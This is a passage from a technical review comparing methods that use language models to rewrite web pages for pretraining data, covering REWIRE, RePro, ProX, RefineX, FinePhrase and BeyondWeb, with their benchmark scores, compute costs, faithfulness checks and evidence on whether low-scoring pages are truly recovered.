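Nguyen and colleagues also compared REWIRE with NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rewrites, mixing each with the same original text. At 1 billion parameters, models trained with NVIDIA's rewrites scored 28.5, slightly worse than with no rewrites. At 3 billion, they scored 36.8 with the 60:40 ratio, compared with 37.5 for REWIRE. But the team used a random sample of NVIDIA's rewrites and only the top tenth of their own, so some of REWIRE's lead could come from the selection rather than the guided rewriting.

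Yu and Xiong (2025) later retested both approaches in *RePro*. They found smaller gains for REWIRE: 0.5 points with 1.4 billion parameters and 0.2 points with 2.8 billion. Wikipedia-style rewriting lowered the score at both sizes.

### Which discarded pages come back

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote every page in the pool, including the high-scoring ones. Of the rewrites they kept, 81.7% came from pages that DCLM's classifier would have discarded, and the other 18.3% came from pages whose original text was also in the top 10%.

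The second figure largely reflects the makeup of the pool, where nine out of ten pages are discarded pages. If a page's original score had no bearing on the score of its rewrite, 90% of the kept rewrites would come from discarded pages. The actual figures imply that a high-scoring page had about an 18% chance of yielding a rewrite good enough to keep, while a discarded page had about a 9% chance. The rank correlation between the scores before and after rewriting is also weak, at 0.18.

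Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can turn low-scoring pages into high-scoring text. It could also mean that a rewrite's score depends mostly on the model that wrote it. A fluent model can make almost anything look like a good answer, and classifiers may give it a high score even when the content is poor. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports this problem with machine translation. After training had begun, NVIDIA found that its classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as everyday conversations and ads.

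Both methods recover text that the classifiers rejected, but not pages that the rules discard. REWIRE starts from DCLM-RefinedWeb, whose pages have all passed the rules and deduplication. NVIDIA exempts only high-scoring pages from its rules, so a low-scoring page must still pass them before the model can rewrite it. Song lyrics that break the punctuation rule, or a page of formulas with too few letters, never reach the rewriting model.

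Some pages that pass the rules contain nothing to recover. One sample that Nguyen and colleagues print is a spam page built around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rest of the page is random words arranged into sentences, with capital letters, full stops and plenty of common words, so it passes rules that measure these features just as real prose would.

### How varied the rewrites are

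A single model that rewrites millions of pages could make them sound alike. To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct two-word sequences in samples of equal length from each kind of text. Original pages had the most, followed by REWIRE's rewrites and then, slightly behind, three kinds of rewritten text from Nemotron-CC. In samples with equal numbers of documents, REWIRE's rewrites and NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rewrites were about equally varied, and both were less varied than the originals.

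REWIRE's kept rewrites vary less in length than high-scoring original pages. The original pages have a median of 764 tokens, but a few extremely long ones, including one of 178,000 tokens in the sample, raise the average to 1,451. The kept rewrites average 719 tokens with a median of 695, and the longest has 6,688. Most are about as long as a thorough chatbot answer. The model could write at most 8,192 tokens per page, including its reasoning, so it could not reproduce a very long document in full.

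The team also plotted documents on a map that places similar ones close together. REWIRE's text mostly fell in a different area from the high-scoring originals, which the team takes as a sign that it broadens the dataset. It may, but a distinctive chatbot style would also separate the rewrites from the originals. Counts of word pairs can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether a page's dialect survived.

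### Whether the model recovers knowledge or adds its own

The rewriting model turned the spam page about Excel into a clear guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into a note, each with numbered steps. The page supplied the topic but none of the steps, so the model must have written the guide from what it learned in training.

A second sample fits the word "recycling" better. The original is an awkwardly worded page about surgery without blood transfusions, with a few Serbian search phrases inserted into its sentences. The rewrite removes those phrases and keeps the main points, including the warning that the approach doesn't suit emergencies. But it adds that avoiding transfusions reduces the risk of complications, which the original doesn't mention, and ends with a paragraph that repeats the argument.

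Nguyen and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between 1,000 pages and their rewrites to see how common large changes are. The average similarity was high, though lower than for Wikipedia-style rewriting. The pages that changed most were usually short and uninformative, or jumbled like a product listing.

They accept that the rewriting model may add knowledge, and even make things up, but argue that this does no harm overall, because models trained with the rewrites did better on tests of factual knowledge. For models with 7 billion parameters, the average score on a set of knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, the score rose from 23.4% to 26.6% in one version and from 36.1% to 40.6% in another.

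Better scores on knowledge tests are a reasonable answer to the worry about errors, at least on subjects the tests cover. But we would also expect better scores if the knowledge came from the 70-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that it came from the discarded pages. Rewriting can also make an error harder to ignore, because a wrong step in a well-written guide looks like any other instruction.

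Maini and colleagues claim that their simpler rewriting adds no knowledge. They compared 1,000 passages with their rewrites and found them closer in meaning than unrelated passages or two halves of the same passage. But they removed outliers first, and those may have been the passages the model changed most. Their results also suggest that the rewrites added some knowledge. Scores rose most on TruthfulQA, from 34.1% with half of C4 to 40.6% with the rewrites added, and they suspect that the chat model corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain falls from 2 points to 1.4.

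The best evidence that rewriting can help without outside knowledge comes from Roberts and colleagues. They trained a model once on 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then trained it to rewrite text using 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They used it to turn the same 5 billion tokens into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and explanations of mathematics, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. Apart from the 1,000 examples, the rewriting model had been trained only on the original text, so it could add little outside information. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted varied web text better than the best model trained on the originals alone.

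In other experiments, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had trained on far more text. A model trained on 32% rewrites did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the training compute, so the rewriting model doesn't set a firm limit on what the new model can learn. But for mathematics and code, the best share of rewrites rose to 100%. Roberts and colleagues connect this to the better mathematical text and code that SmolLM2 had trained on, which the new model could learn from only through the rewrites.

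So rewriting can help both by presenting the same content in a more useful form and by adding knowledge from the rewriting model. But FineWeb-Edu's pages are high-scoring, and nobody has repeated the same-size experiment on discarded pages. A model without outside knowledge would have no useful content to draw on in a page like the one about Excel.

### The cost

Nguyen and colleagues report that REWIRE takes about 88,000 H100 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens, and they generated about 400 billion. For comparison, Su and colleagues needed about 41,000 H100 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens.

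The ratio is worse for REWIRE's own models, because REWIRE discards nine tenths of the text it generates. To get 34.5 billion tokens of rewrites for the 7-billion-parameter model, it generated 345 billion, which would take about 300,000 GPU-hours. Scaling down NVIDIA's figure suggests that training the model on 138 billion tokens took around 5,000 GPU-hours. By this rough estimate, the rewriting took 60 times as many GPU-hours as the training.

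Nguyen and colleagues reply that a developer can generate the rewrites once and use them for many models and many epochs. That is true, and it matters most for large models, because training compute grows with the model's size while the compute for rewriting stays the same. Training a model with about 420 billion parameters on the same 138 billion tokens would take roughly as much compute as generating the rewrites. But a developer would normally train a model of that size on far more text, and would have to generate more rewrites to keep the same mixture.

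Roberts and colleagues include the cost of rewriting when they work out how much of it to do. They count the total number of arithmetic operations as

total = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

where *N* is the number of parameters in the new model, *D* is the number of training tokens, *M* is the number of parameters in the rewriting model, and *R* is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The second term covers reading each original and writing the new version. It assumes that the developer keeps every rewrite and uses it once.

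With SmolLM2 as the rewriting model, the best share of rewritten text for predicting general web text was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². The share grows because part of a larger compute budget goes into a larger model, so rewriting takes up less of the total. REWIRE's rewriting model has about 40 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, so by this formula each rewritten token takes about 40 times as much computation, not counting the reasoning and the discarded rewrites.

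Using a smaller rewriting model is therefore the obvious way to save compute. Maini and colleagues found that rewrites from a 1.8-billion-parameter model worked about as well as those from Mistral-7B, and both worked better than those from a 13-billion-parameter model. These were simple paraphrases, and REWIRE requires much more than paraphrasing. But according to a conference summary of *RePro*, a specially trained 1-billion-parameter rewriting model is roughly 87 times faster than the leading alternative. If that speedup applied to REWIRE's figures, rewriting the 345-billion-token pool would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, less than the estimated time to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

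## RePro: training a small model to rewrite faithfully

REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model is expensive to run, and its output can differ greatly from the source page. Yu and Xiong illustrate this with a web page called "5 Facts About Gallipoli", a short bulleted list about a First World War campaign in Turkey. REWIRE turned it into a six-paragraph essay that covers the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, three battles and the resignation of Winston Churchill, none of which the page mentions. Simple paraphrasing with a smaller model costs less, but it also drops and adds content.

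RePro uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite pages, rather than relying on prompting alone. The model is either OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters or Qwen3 with 4 billion. It writes several versions of a page, a formula scores them for quality and faithfulness to the original, and training makes the model more likely to write versions like the high-scoring ones. Yu and Xiong want faithfulness partly to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human text.

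### The four rewards

The score of a rewrite is a weighted sum:

reward = 3 × quality gain + 1 × meaning + 1 × structure + 1 × length

The quality gain is the rewrite's DataMan score minus the original's. DataMan is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates a text from 1 to 5 overall and on 13 criteria such as coherence, topic focus and professionalism. *DataMan* (2025) reports that the model's overall score is right 81.3% of the time and that it confuses very poor and very good texts in only 0.2% of cases.

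The other three terms are checks, worth 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if it fails:

- For meaning, the rewrite needs a BERTScore of at least 0.65. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other, using a language model's representation of what the words mean in context, so a good synonym costs little.
- For structure, Qwen3-4B judges whether the rewrite has the same kind of layout as the original, such as paragraphs, a bulleted list or program code.
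- For length, the rewrite may be at most 1.25 times as long as the original. There is no minimum.

The meaning check is fairly lenient. Yu and Xiong set the threshold at 0.65 because about two thirds of the rewrites they got by prompting alone reached it.

The reward weights let a large enough gain in quality make up for a loss of faithfulness. Copying a page unchanged scores 3 points, because it passes every check but doesn't improve quality. A rewrite that raises the DataMan score by one point and passes every check scores 6, the same as a rewrite that raises it by two points and fails every check.

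Yu and Xiong trained the model on 41,000 pages with a DataMan score below 5, since a page with the top score can't improve. The model writes eight versions of each page, and training shifts it toward the versions whose reward is above the average of the eight and away from those below it. A small penalty keeps the model close to where it started. No person or larger model has to supply examples of good rewrites.

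### What happens without the faithfulness rewards

When Yu and Xiong set the weights of the three checks to zero, the DataMan score rose quickly and all three kinds of faithfulness fell. The model's version of the Gallipoli page is again an essay, with a paragraph on strategy and another on national memory. It also dates the start of the operation to May 19, 1915, although the landings took place on April 25. The original gives only the year, so the model added the wrong date.

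Removing only the meaning reward lowered the average BERTScore from 0.75 to 0.56, below the 0.69 for prompting. Removing only the structure reward made the model produce too many headings and lists, and removing only the length reward made its texts much longer.

To test whether this matters for pretraining, Yu and Xiong trained models with 400 million parameters on equal parts of original and rewritten text. The rewrites came from differently trained versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model.

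| Source of the rewrites | CORE |
|---|---|
| None, original text only | 19.0 |
| Prompting | 19.8 |
| Training on GPT-4o's rewrites | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, quality reward only | 19.5 |
| Training on GPT-4o's rewrites, then all four rewards | 20.8 |
| All four rewards | 21.7 |

Rewarding quality alone did no better than prompting, even though it produced text that DataMan rated very highly. The checks account for 2.2 points of the full method's 2.7-point gain, which is the paper's best evidence that faithfulness is useful for training. Starting by training the model to imitate GPT-4o slightly raised scores on knowledge tests but lowered the overall score.

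The choice of quality score also matters. When Yu and Xiong used the DCLM classifier's score as the reward instead of DataMan's, the model soon learned to score well just by adopting an academic tone. Its rewrite of the Gallipoli page became a description of the page, which opens "The text outlines five significant facts" and leaves out the casualty figures. A third score, which estimated how much each text would help a model in training, gave such a weak signal that the model stopped rewriting.

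DataMan works better than the DCLM classifier as a reward but worse as a filter. In a test with models of 1.4 billion parameters, original pages selected by DataMan gave a CORE score of 25.6, barely above the 25.0 for random pages, while pages selected by the DCLM classifier gave 28.6. A classifier can be good at selecting among pages that people wrote and still give high scores to bad text from a model trained to raise those scores.

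### Results

The main experiments copy REWIRE's design, with a sample of 72 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. Yu and Xiong used the DCLM classifier to select 7.2 billion tokens of original text and 7.2 billion of rewrites, and trained each model on 28.8 billion tokens. For models with 2.8 billion parameters, they instead used a sample of 144 billion tokens and trained on about 56 billion.

The RePro paper compares its method with REWIRE, with Wikipedia-style paraphrasing by Mistral-7B, and with ProX, which edits pages without rewriting them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues introduced ProX in *Programming Every Example* (2024). The RePro paper's CORE scores use slightly different tasks from those in other papers, with MMLU in place of CommonsenseQA.

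| Training text | CORE, 400M | CORE, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, top 10% | 19.0 | 28.6 |
| Originals, top 20% | 18.9 | 27.1 |
| Originals and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 19.5 | 28.3 |
| Originals and ProX edits | 19.6 | 29.0 |
| Originals and REWIRE rewrites | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| Originals and RePro rewrites, 1B rewriter | 21.7 | 29.7 |
| Originals and RePro rewrites, 4B rewriter | 21.7 | 29.9 |

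RePro comes first at both sizes, and the 1-billion-parameter rewriter does almost as well as the larger one. Wikipedia-style rewriting gets worse as the trained model grows. It raised the score by 0.5 points at 400 million parameters but lowered it by 0.2 at 1.4 billion and by 1.4 at 2.8 billion, where it scored 34.0 against 35.4 for the originals alone. So a developer can use a lot of compute on rewriting and get a worse model than one trained on the good pages repeated.

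Yu and Xiong drew the original text three times with different random seeds, trained a 400-million-parameter model on each draw, and got scores of 18.96, 18.99 and 19.01. If scores always varied this little, even a difference of a tenth of a point would be meaningful. But repeated runs in *Beyond a Single Extractor* differed by up to 1.9 points, so the close agreement between Yu and Xiong's runs may be partly luck. RePro's gain of 2.7 points at 400 million parameters is convincing because it exceeds the variation in both sets of runs. Its gain of 1.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters and its 0.9-point lead over REWIRE are less certain.

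The comparison with REWIRE was not quite even, because Yu and Xiong used rewrites of different pages, released by REWIRE's developers. They therefore ran REWIRE's prompt on their own pages, with Qwen3-4B as the rewriting model. A 400-million-parameter model trained with these rewrites scored 19.9, compared with 21.7 for RePro using the same rewriting model and pages. When RePro rewrote a separate set of pages, as REWIRE had done, its score rose to 22.0.

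At 1.4 billion parameters, REWIRE still scored higher than RePro on world knowledge (31.2 against 30.3) and reading comprehension (23.4 against 20.8). Yu and Xiong attribute the lead in world knowledge to facts that REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model adds from its own training. RePro's 1-billion-parameter model has far less knowledge to add, so RePro's gains are more likely to come from the pages themselves.

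RePro's rewrites also work better on their own than REWIRE's earlier ones. A 400-million-parameter model scored 20.2 when trained only on RePro's rewrites, 19.0 when trained only on originals, and 18.7 when trained only on REWIRE's rewrites. Mixing originals and rewrites still gave the best result, 21.7.

### Cost

Training the 1-billion-parameter model and rewriting the 72 billion tokens with it took 727 H100 GPU-hours, including 29 for training. The 4-billion-parameter model took 1,728 hours in total, and Wikipedia-style paraphrasing with Mistral-7B took 2,095. Yu and Xiong put REWIRE at 63,360 hours, about 87 times the total for the 1-billion-parameter model.

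Even so, rewriting takes a lot of compute at this scale. To match RePro's total compute, Yu and Xiong gave a model trained on original text four times as many training tokens, which implies that rewriting took about three times as much compute as pretraining. That model scored 27.9, against 29.7 for RePro.

The comparison disadvantages the originals. The longer run used the top 40% of the pages and scored lower than the 28.6 that the top 10% had reached with a quarter of the training. Much of the extra compute therefore went to training on weaker text. More passes over the top 10% or 20%, with stronger weight decay, might have closed some of the gap.

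### How much of the gain comes from discarded pages

Of the rewrites that Yu and Xiong kept, 63.5% came from low-scoring pages, compared with 81.7% for REWIRE. If low-scoring means outside the top 10%, as it did for REWIRE, a high-scoring page was about five times as likely as a low-scoring one to yield a rewrite good enough to keep. With REWIRE, it was twice as likely.

One would expect a lower share from a more faithful method. If a rewrite stays close to its page, its score depends more on the page's content, and a page with little content seldom becomes a high-scoring text.

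Yu and Xiong tested whether RePro helps mainly by repeating good pages in new words. When they used only rewrites of low-scoring pages, the mixture kept 77% of the gain, so most of the benefit can come from text that the classifier would have discarded. This tests recovery more directly than anything in the REWIRE experiments, although it doesn't separate the effect of those pages' content from that of the improved writing.

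The method can recover only so much from one pool. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, CORE was highest with equal amounts of originals and rewrites, about the same with twice as many rewrites as originals, and lower with three times as many, at which point the selection included weaker rewrites. But the equal mixture also beat a selection of originals from a pool four times as large, so a developer who had run out of crawled text would have gained more from rewriting than from quadrupling the crawl.

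### What "faithful" covers

Yu and Xiong checked faithfulness by listing the key points of the original pages and having a model judge whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer points than rewrites from the prompted methods.

This check only detects lost points, so a rewrite that keeps every point and invents five more would still score 100%. The length limit restricts additions but leaves room for small ones. For example, RePro's version of the Gallipoli page says the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which isn't in the original. It also changes a list of deaths to a list of casualties, a word that usually includes the wounded.

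RePro also doesn't always preserve layout. In one of the paper's samples, it turned the Gallipoli bullets into separate sentences under a new title, and in another it turned a one-paragraph recipe into five numbered steps. These are only samples, though. Across 30,000 texts, RePro kept the mix of plain text, Markdown and forum-style pages closer to the original than prompting did.

RePro has no reward for preserving tone. One of the samples is a forum answer to a programming question about shifting the bits of a number. The original begins "i THINK since FF is 1111 1111" and quickly reaches the correct result. The rewrite begins "Consider the binary representation of 0xFF" and reads like a textbook. It keeps every step of the reasoning but loses the hesitation, the lower-case "i" and the sense of someone typing a quick answer. The DCLM classifier placed the original in the bottom 5% of pages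 and the rewrite in the top 3%.

Yu and Xiong write that RePro preserves writing style along with structure and genre, which is hard to square with this example. Each part of the reward lets such a change through:

- BERTScore treats wording with the same meaning as a close match, and the threshold is lenient.
- The instructions to the structure judge mention style, but they say to ignore the words, and all the examples concern layout.
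- DataMan's criteria include professionalism, so a casual answer plausibly has more to gain from becoming formal than from staying as it is.

The prompt pushes the same way, since it asks for a paraphrase in "high-quality and clear English". The final selection of rewrites for the dataset does too, because it still uses the DCLM classifier, which overrated text with an academic tone when it served as a reward.

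The model's most frequent changes are also to wording. Yu and Xiong had a language model label the operations in 100 rewrites. The most common was paraphrasing, which includes correcting grammar and making sentences more fluent. Removing ads and other clutter came second, followed by clarifying, reorganizing and summarizing. This training doesn't teach the model to distinguish mistakes from dialect features, or reward it for keeping either.

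### Editing without rewriting: ProX and RefineX

A more conservative approach leaves the author's sentences alone and removes the material around them. In ProX, a small model reads a page and writes a very short program, which ordinary software then runs on the text. The method takes little compute because the model never has to generate the text. Zhou and colleagues used about 192 GPU-hours to process 60 billion tokens, on an older type of GPU than RePro's.

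ProX uses two models in sequence. The first outputs a command to keep or drop each page. The second goes through the remaining pages in pieces and can delete a range of lines, replace one string with another, or leave the piece as it is. Replacement is meant for noise such as stray links and codes. Both models learned from examples that Llama 3 labeled.

Zhou and colleagues trained 750-million-parameter models on about 26 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy on ten tests. Raw text from the RedPajama-V2 web dataset gave 42.1%, and the best set of hand-written rules gave 42.8%. Dropping pages with ProX gave 43.5%, and editing the remaining pages raised this to 44.6%. The full method added less on datasets that had already passed stricter filters, for example 0.9 points on FineWeb-Edu compared with 3.1 on C4.

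The editing helps, but ProX removes most of the text it discards by dropping whole pages. It kept only 23% to 29% of the tokens in RedPajama-V2. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the first stage cut about 15 billion tokens to 5.5 billion, and line editing then cut these to 4.7 billion. ProX also learned from its examples to treat a lack of educational value as a reason for removal. The full method therefore still filters out pages, and only its editing stage offers a way to recover text.

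In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the short editing programs but allowed only deletion. They thought ProX's training examples were unreliable because a large model has to decide what to change and write the edits as a program at the same time. They instead had Qwen2.5-72B clean up 5 million pages directly, then compared each result with its original to find the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other. They kept the deletions, ignored small insertions and replacements, and discarded any page with an insertion or replacement of 20 characters or more. About 2 million examples remained, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned from them which lines and strings to delete.

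The comparison shows how hard it is to keep a large model from rewriting. Qwen2.5-72B was prompted only to delete text and to preserve the original spelling and punctuation exactly. It still introduced between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000, depending on the quality of the pages. ProX's editor introduced at most 0.3, and RefineX introduced none because it cannot add words. In one of the paper's illustrations, the large model changed "don't sleep well" to "experience impaired sleep quality". RefineX left that sentence unchanged and removed the ad that followed.

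RefineX also did somewhat better than ProX's editor in pretraining. On raw text, models with 750 million parameters averaged 42.9% with RefineX, 42.4% with ProX's editor and 41.6% with no editing. At 350 million parameters, the averages were 41.0%, 40.6% and 39.6%. Bi and colleagues emphasize a larger gain from RefineX, from 42.0% to 44.7%, on pages that ProX's first stage had already filtered. But the scores behind the 42.0% match those for FineWeb's rules on nine of the ten tests, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. RefineX also scored higher than ProX's editor on the same pages, 44.7% against 43.5%, and that comparison doesn't depend on the 42.0%.

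Deletion can only help a page that contains some good text, and it doesn't fix useful content that is written in a rambling way. Bi and colleagues sorted pages by DataMan score and found that RefineX deleted everything on 68% of pages that scored 1 and 20% of pages that scored 2. It raised the scores of 42% of the pages that scored 2, while free rewriting by the large model raised the scores of 69%.

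Yu and Xiong's table shows roughly how much lower a model scores when a developer chooses ProX's conservative edits over RePro's rewriting. ProX scored 2.0 points below RePro at 400 million parameters and 0.9 below it at 1.4 billion. At the larger size, it tied with REWIRE, whose rewriting model has more than 200 times as many parameters as ProX's editor. ProX also beat Wikipedia-style rewriting at both sizes, while leaving nearly all the words it kept unchanged. Yu and Xiong couldn't include RefineX because its code and data weren't public.

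## FinePhrase and BeyondWeb: what the gain from rewriting comes from

Yu and Xiong got most of RePro's gain from rewrites of low-scoring pages alone. This gain counts as recovery of discarded text only if it comes from the content of those pages. But a rewriting model can produce useful training text without using much of a page's content, so the gain could also come from a format that resembles the tests or from knowledge that the rewriting model already had.

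The explanations predict different results:

- If content matters most, rewrites of new pages should help more than rewrites of pages that are already in the training data.
- If format matters most, the prompt should matter more than the source page, and the gains should be largest on tests that look like the rewrites. A small amount of rewritten text might be enough, since a model can learn a format quickly.
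- If the rewriting model's knowledge matters most, models that know more should produce better training text, even from poor pages.

All three could be true to some degree. Three large studies give evidence on how much each one matters.

### FinePhrase: prompts and rewriting models

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens of rewritten text to compare prompts, rewriting models and source pages. Most of the team works at Hugging Face, which made FineWeb. In the standard experiment, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trains on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. Both halves come from FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores 4 or 5 out of 5, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 does the rewriting. The trained model's score is its average over 12 tests. When the team repeated some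 runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so score differences smaller than that mean little.

The team tried twelve prompts on the same pages. It wrote four of them, which turn a page into a math problem (scoring 15.3), a table with a question (14.8), a list of frequently asked questions (14.5), or a tutorial (14.3). All four beat DCLM, the best of the original datasets, which scored 13.8. REWIRE's prompt scored 13.7 and Wikipedia-style paraphrasing 13.1.

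The text in these experiments came from FineWeb, so the effect of rewriting should be measured against FineWeb rather than DCLM, although DCLM is a demanding baseline. A model trained only on the high-scoring FineWeb originals scored 11.8. Even Wikipedia-style paraphrasing improved on that by 1.3 points, and the FAQ format improved on it by 2.6. With the same source pages and the same rewriting model, the worst of the twelve prompts gained nothing and the best gained 3.5 points, so the format matters a great deal.

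The gains are also uneven across tests. About half of the FAQ format's gain comes from SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage. The SQuAD score rose from 34.5 to 50.2, while the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can continue a passage sensibly, rose only from 7.5 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn that a better match with the tests' format is not the same as better pretraining data.

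Another experiment varied the share of rewritten text, using a different rewriting model, SmolLM2, and averaging scores over the four new formats. With 10% rewritten text the score was 15.1, 3.3 points above the originals alone. Raising the share to 80% added only 1.7 points more. Two billion tokens of rewrites, made from the same kind of pages as the rest of the data, can hardly have added much new content from the web, but a model could learn a great deal from them about answering questions.

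Most of the evidence suggests that the gain doesn't come from the rewriting model's knowledge. With the math prompt, rewriting with Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters led to scores of 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8. Only the smallest version, with 270 million parameters, was clearly worse, at 13.8. Size helped a little with REWIRE's more complicated prompt, where the 4-billion-parameter model did best.

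Accuracy doesn't seem to matter much either. SmolLM2 was the best of six model families, averaging 16.6 over the four formats, compared with 14.5 for Qwen3. Yet only 57% of the equations in its math problems were correct, compared with 79% of Qwen3's, and 23% of its math problems contained no numbers.

Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2 did better because its output is more varied. Of 10,000 texts that Qwen3 wrote, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. But Granite 3.1's most common opening was rarer than SmolLM2's, and Granite's texts gave an average of only 14.9. SmolLM2 may also have done better because its earlier training included rewriting tasks.

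These comparisons show that more knowledge in the rewriting model doesn't help on these tests. Its knowledge may still contribute something, because even a small current model has usually trained on trillions of tokens, far more than the 21 billion in these runs.

The team used SmolLM2 and the four formats to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Generating it took about 14,700 GPU-hours. Per token, that is roughly a thirtieth of the GPU time REWIRE used.

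### FinePhrase: low-scoring and high-scoring source pages

In REWIRE, scores before and after rewriting correlated only weakly, which suggested that the source page has little influence on how its rewrite scores. Niklaus and colleagues tested how the source page affects training. They used the same prompts to rewrite pages that scored 4 or 5 and pages that scored 0 or 1. In both cases, the other half of the training text was original, high-scoring text.

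| Prompt | High-scoring source, 1B rewriter | Low-scoring source, 1B rewriter | High-scoring source, 12B rewriter | Low-scoring source, 12B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ | 14.45 | 14.39 | 13.87 | 13.28 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 12.99 | 14.23 | 13.43 |
| Continue the text | 13.73 | 13.52 | 14.79 | 13.40 |
| Summarize | 13.02 | 12.49 | 11.54 | 11.52 |

Rewriting high-scoring pages did better than rewriting low-scoring pages in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 points on average, although several of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Rewriting high-scoring pages gained an average of 1.9 points over the 11.8 for high-scoring originals alone. Rewriting low-scoring pages gained 1.3, about two thirds as much.

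With the FAQ prompt and the smaller rewriting model, the source made no difference. The model may have needed little more than each page's topic, so this result is weaker evidence for recovery than it appears. Its instructions were to "extract or infer" the questions a reader would have about the topic and then answer them. With the tutorial prompt, which requires preserving all essential information, the source made a difference of 1.3 points. However, the 12-billion-parameter version wrote worse FAQs from the low-scoring pages, when it should have written better ones if the model were simply using its own knowledge.

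The other half of the data mattered more than the pages used for the rewrites, so rewrites of poor pages can't replace good original text. With tutorials made from low-scoring pages, the score was 13.0 when the other half was high-scoring FineWeb text, 12.6 with DCLM, 10.8 with Cosmopedia's model-written textbooks, and 9.6 with low-scoring FineWeb text.

Another pair of runs helps show which pages to rewrite when a developer has equal amounts of high-scoring and low-scoring text and can rewrite only one half. Turning the low-scoring half into tutorials gave 13.0, while turning the high-scoring half into tutorials and leaving the low-scoring pages unchanged gave 13.6. The small difference favors rewriting the better pages.

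No run combined high-scoring originals with unrewritten low-scoring pages, so we can't tell how much of the 1.3-point gain came from rewriting the low-scoring pages and how much came from including them at all.

### BeyondWeb

BeyondWeb is a method from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. It rewrites pages in many formats and styles. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Maini also led the work on *Rephrasing the Web*. The company hasn't published the full set of prompts or the data, so nobody else can check the main results.

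For those results, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. The scores are averages over 14 tests.

| Training text | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, original web text | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
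| With Nemotron-CC's high-scoring rewrites | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

BeyondWeb leads NVIDIA's rewrites by 2 to 3 points and plain web text by about 7. But its source was a selected subset of DCLM, while the question-and-answer rewrites came from the lightly filtered RedPajama. Some of the lead over those two rows could come from choosing better pages. The gains from question-and-answer rewrites also came early in training and then leveled off, which fits the idea that a model soon learns what it can from one format.

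The smaller experiments are more useful here. The team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. In every run, 10 billion of those tokens were the same selection of high-scoring text, and only the other 10 billion changed.

| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same high-scoring pages again | 45.5 |
| Low-scoring pages, original | 45.6 |
| Low-scoring pages, rewritten | 48.6 |
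| The same high-scoring pages, rewritten | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

This experiment includes a run that FinePhrase's lacks, which adds the low-scoring pages without rewriting them. That run gained almost nothing over repeating the high-scoring pages, while rewriting the low-scoring pages first gained 3.0 points. Rewriting the high-scoring pages also gained 3.7 points over repeating them, even though the model already had those pages and received no new content from the web. This weakens the evidence that the 3.0 points came from recovering discarded text.

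"Low-scoring" is a looser label here than in FinePhrase, because the pages were a random sample of RedPajama and included some that a classifier would have kept. Using only pages that scored low might have given worse results.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues also tested the effect of format without rewriting. Only about 4% of RedPajama is conversational text, such as forum questions, customer support and transcripts. Raising the share to 20% increased the average score from 43.2 to 44.0, and raising it to 50% added only 0.1 more. The total gain is much smaller than the gain from rewriting. But real forum threads are messier than a list of questions and answers, so the test may understate how much a format close to the benchmarks can help.

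Two simple prompts help separate the effect of added knowledge from the effect of presentation. A summary should add nothing that isn't on the page, while a continuation lets the model add what it knows. Summaries raised the score from 45.5 to 46.7 and continuations raised it to 46.2, while more elaborate rewriting reached 49.2. Niklaus and colleagues later tested the same two prompts as examples of BeyondWeb's approach and found that they didn't beat DCLM. But DatologyAI had used the prompts as simple baselines, so that result is weak evidence about BeyondWeb.

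As in FinePhrase, the most knowledgeable rewriting model didn't produce the best training text. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters did, although it had the lowest benchmark scores of the four models. Size mattered at the low end, though. Rewriting with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2, and the smallest achieved only half of the largest one's gain.

### Mixing rewrites with the raw crawl

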